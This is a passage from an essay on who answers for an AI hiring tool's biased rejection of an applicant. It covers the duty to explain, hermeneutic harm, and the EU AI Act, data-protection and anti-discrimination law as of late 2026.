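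Separating the three kinds of responsibility is helpful because April may want different things from different people. Herbert can apologise for not opening her file. Only the developer may be able to find out why the software ranked her last, and only the employer can say why it trusted software that did this. Herbert's apology would not replace those answers. The separation also helps a designer see what an explainer is for. If Herbert is to be answerable for the rejection, the explainer has to give him reasons he can assess and pass on to April.

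But the three kinds of responsibility don't determine who should do what next, or how severely to judge two parties who are both accountable. For example, knowing that the developer is answerable for its choice of data doesn't settle whether the developer or the employer should pay for an audit. The structures also cover only the conversation between a person and an AI explainer, which leaves out the developer, April's prospective employer, and April herself, who loses the job.

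Medsker and Virmani assign duties more directly. Developers should restrict what their systems can do and document the systems' limits honestly. Organisations that deploy the systems should decide what permissions they get and make sure staff can really overrule them. Staff need the reasons for a proposed action and the data behind it, enough time to consider them, and an ability to refuse that is built into the system rather than only written in a policy. Medsker and Virmani also think operators need protection from blame for harms they couldn't prevent.

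This is mostly sensible, but Medsker and Virmani place developers closest to the harm, and in hiring the employer is closer. Each duty should go to whoever can carry it out. The developer can retrain the model. The employer can give Herbert fewer files and more time, and stop penalising him for disagreeing. Herbert can read the files he is given and report a ranking that looks wrong. Protecting operators shouldn't excuse a manager who had the time and authority to check but didn't.

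### What April is owed

*Tasking AI Fairly* (Alpsancar and Stamboliev, 2026), a chapter in the same book as Rohlfing and colleagues' proposal, comes closer to April's position. It discusses SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud, and argues that fairness depends on how vulnerable people are to what an organisation does with software, and isn't a technical property of the software itself. A ranking error that loses a well-connected applicant one of several offers may deprive another applicant of her only chance.

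Most arguments for explainable AI, including that of Baum and colleagues, start from the decision-maker's need to know what she is doing. Coeckelbergh accepts this reason and adds a second. A responsible person is responsible *to* someone, whom he calls the responsibility patient, and that person can rightfully demand reasons for a decision that affects her. If Herbert can't explain April's rejection, he doesn't know what he is doing, and he also can't give her the answer he owes her.

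The second reason has further consequences. Herbert might understand a ranking perfectly but tell April nothing, and then he would meet his own need for knowledge but not her claim to an explanation. Coeckelbergh also concludes that explaining is a task for people, because he assumes that only they can really give reasons. A system needs to be transparent enough for Herbert to answer April, but it doesn't need to be able to answer her itself. Developers should ask people like April what they would want to know, because nobody can infer that from the software.

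Coeckelbergh doesn't think Herbert owes April a complete causal history. People never give one another that. They select what is relevant to the person asking, and he thinks we should probably not ask more of users of AI than of anyone else. Being selective makes the duty manageable, but it also gives Herbert some room to choose what suits him. April might also want to know how she compared with the person who got the job, and the company may refuse to say in order to protect that person's privacy. The duty to answer must therefore have limits, and knowing that the decision affects April isn't enough to determine them.

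Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, describe how a person who gets no answer can suffer hermeneutic harm, the pain of being unable to make sense of what happened. People have general expectations, for example that a strong applicant will at least get an interview. When something violates an expectation, they can revise their understanding of what happened ("I interviewed badly") or the expectation itself ("qualifications don't count for much"). Hermeneutic harm occurs when they can do neither.

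One of their cases is close to April's. A highly qualified man applies to a multinational company, which summarily rejects him. The human-resources team tells him that an AI system weighed a massive number of data points, but nobody can say which ones or how. This can hurt him even if the system is unbiased. He can't tell whether there was a good reason for the rejection, so he can't decide whether he or the company misjudged his abilities.

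An explanation doesn't help if the person can't use it. In another case, a bank turns down a small-business owner's loan application and sends her a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. The bank's technical staff go through it with her and identify many of the features the model evaluated, but they can't tell her how much any part of her application affected the decision. The file is useful to the bank's developers, who want to check the model, but she still doesn't know why she was refused the loan.

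Rebera and colleagues think explainable AI can reduce this kind of harm but can't remove it, because making sense of an event takes more than knowing its cause. A person may also need to know whose act it was. They quote Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was tortured and murdered in apartheid South Africa. She told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." April has suffered a far smaller wrong, but she may also want to know whom she would be forgiving, and she couldn't learn that from even a complete account of the software.

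This concern can conflict with Coeckelbergh's. Rebera and colleagues say that an account must be coherent and fit a person's other beliefs to help her make sense of an event, and that its truth matters less. If the company tells April that she lacked experience, she may believe it, feel better and apply elsewhere. But she would still not have the answer she was owed, and the next Black woman to apply would face the same software. Rebera and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can help someone make sense of a decision and still be unsatisfactory in other ways. So when the two aims conflict, the company should tell April the truth, which she can also take to a lawyer, even if it is harder to live with.

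### What European law requires in December 2026

Suppose Herbert's company is in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. *AI Act*, an official guide from the European Commission, lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among them. Under the Act, the developer is a "provider" and the employer is a "deployer".

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

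| Rule | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Companies must support their staff in learning about AI | In force, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Providers must design systems so that people can understand, question and override them | From 2 December 2027 for hiring |
| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | Employers must assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, keep logs and tell applicants they are using it | From 2 December 2027 for hiring |
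| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | People can ask the deployer about the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Since 2 August 2026, but of doubtful use before December 2027 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers are liable for certain kinds of damage from defective software | For products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive | It would have made fault easier to prove in claims about AI | Withdrawn in 2025 |

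The division of duties is sensible. The provider has to make oversight possible, and the employer has to assign it to someone able to do it. Article 14 even mentions that overseers should be aware of automation bias. But none of this binds Herbert's company yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards on how companies should comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

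Critics disagree about what is wrong with the delay. Medsker and Virmani see it as a retreat from accountability just as companies are using more AI agents. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 is the provision closest to Coeckelbergh's argument, because the person affected holds it and can use it against the employer. The Omnibus neither changed nor postponed this right. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies hiring software as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that until then there are no high-risk hiring systems to ask about. April could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in the Act's annex, which names recruitment, and that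 the legislators would have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

The Act also exempts some older products. It will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the December 2027 date only if the system's design later changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. An employer could therefore buy hiring software in 2029 and owe none of these duties, as long as its design hadn't changed since 2027. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. How many systems remain exempt will depend largely on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change to its design.

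The Omnibus weakens one excuse for not testing software for bias, the lack of data on characteristics such as sexual orientation. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such sensitive data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to employers who use those systems, but doesn't require them to test for bias. An employer that never tests can now less easily claim that the law prevented it, which strengthens the case for holding it accountable.

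April could also turn to data-protection law. In 2019 Coeckelbergh described the General Data Protection Regulation as giving people a right to information about automated decisions, but not to an explanation. But in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the regulation, an Austrian woman who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles that had actually produced the result. The right concerns automated decisions, so Herbert's involvement might defeat April's claim. In 2023, however, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision where the lender relied heavily on it. If Herbert approves every recommendation without opening the file, April can argue that the decision was automated.

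The rules on compensation help April less. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. This would matter a great deal to a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial loss aren't enough, so April could claim only if the rejection had made her ill and a defect in the software was the cause.

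The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make compensation easier to obtain in cases like hers, and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

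April's best route may be the older law against discrimination in employment. If she can establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, and it can lose even if nobody intended to discriminate. Her difficulty is getting those facts. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in Germany whom a company had twice rejected without an interview and without saying whether it had hired someone else. The court held that EU law gave Meister no right to that information, but that the company's refusal to provide any could count as evidence against it. If an employer tells April only that the software decided, and can't or won't explain how, she may therefore be able to use that as part of her case.
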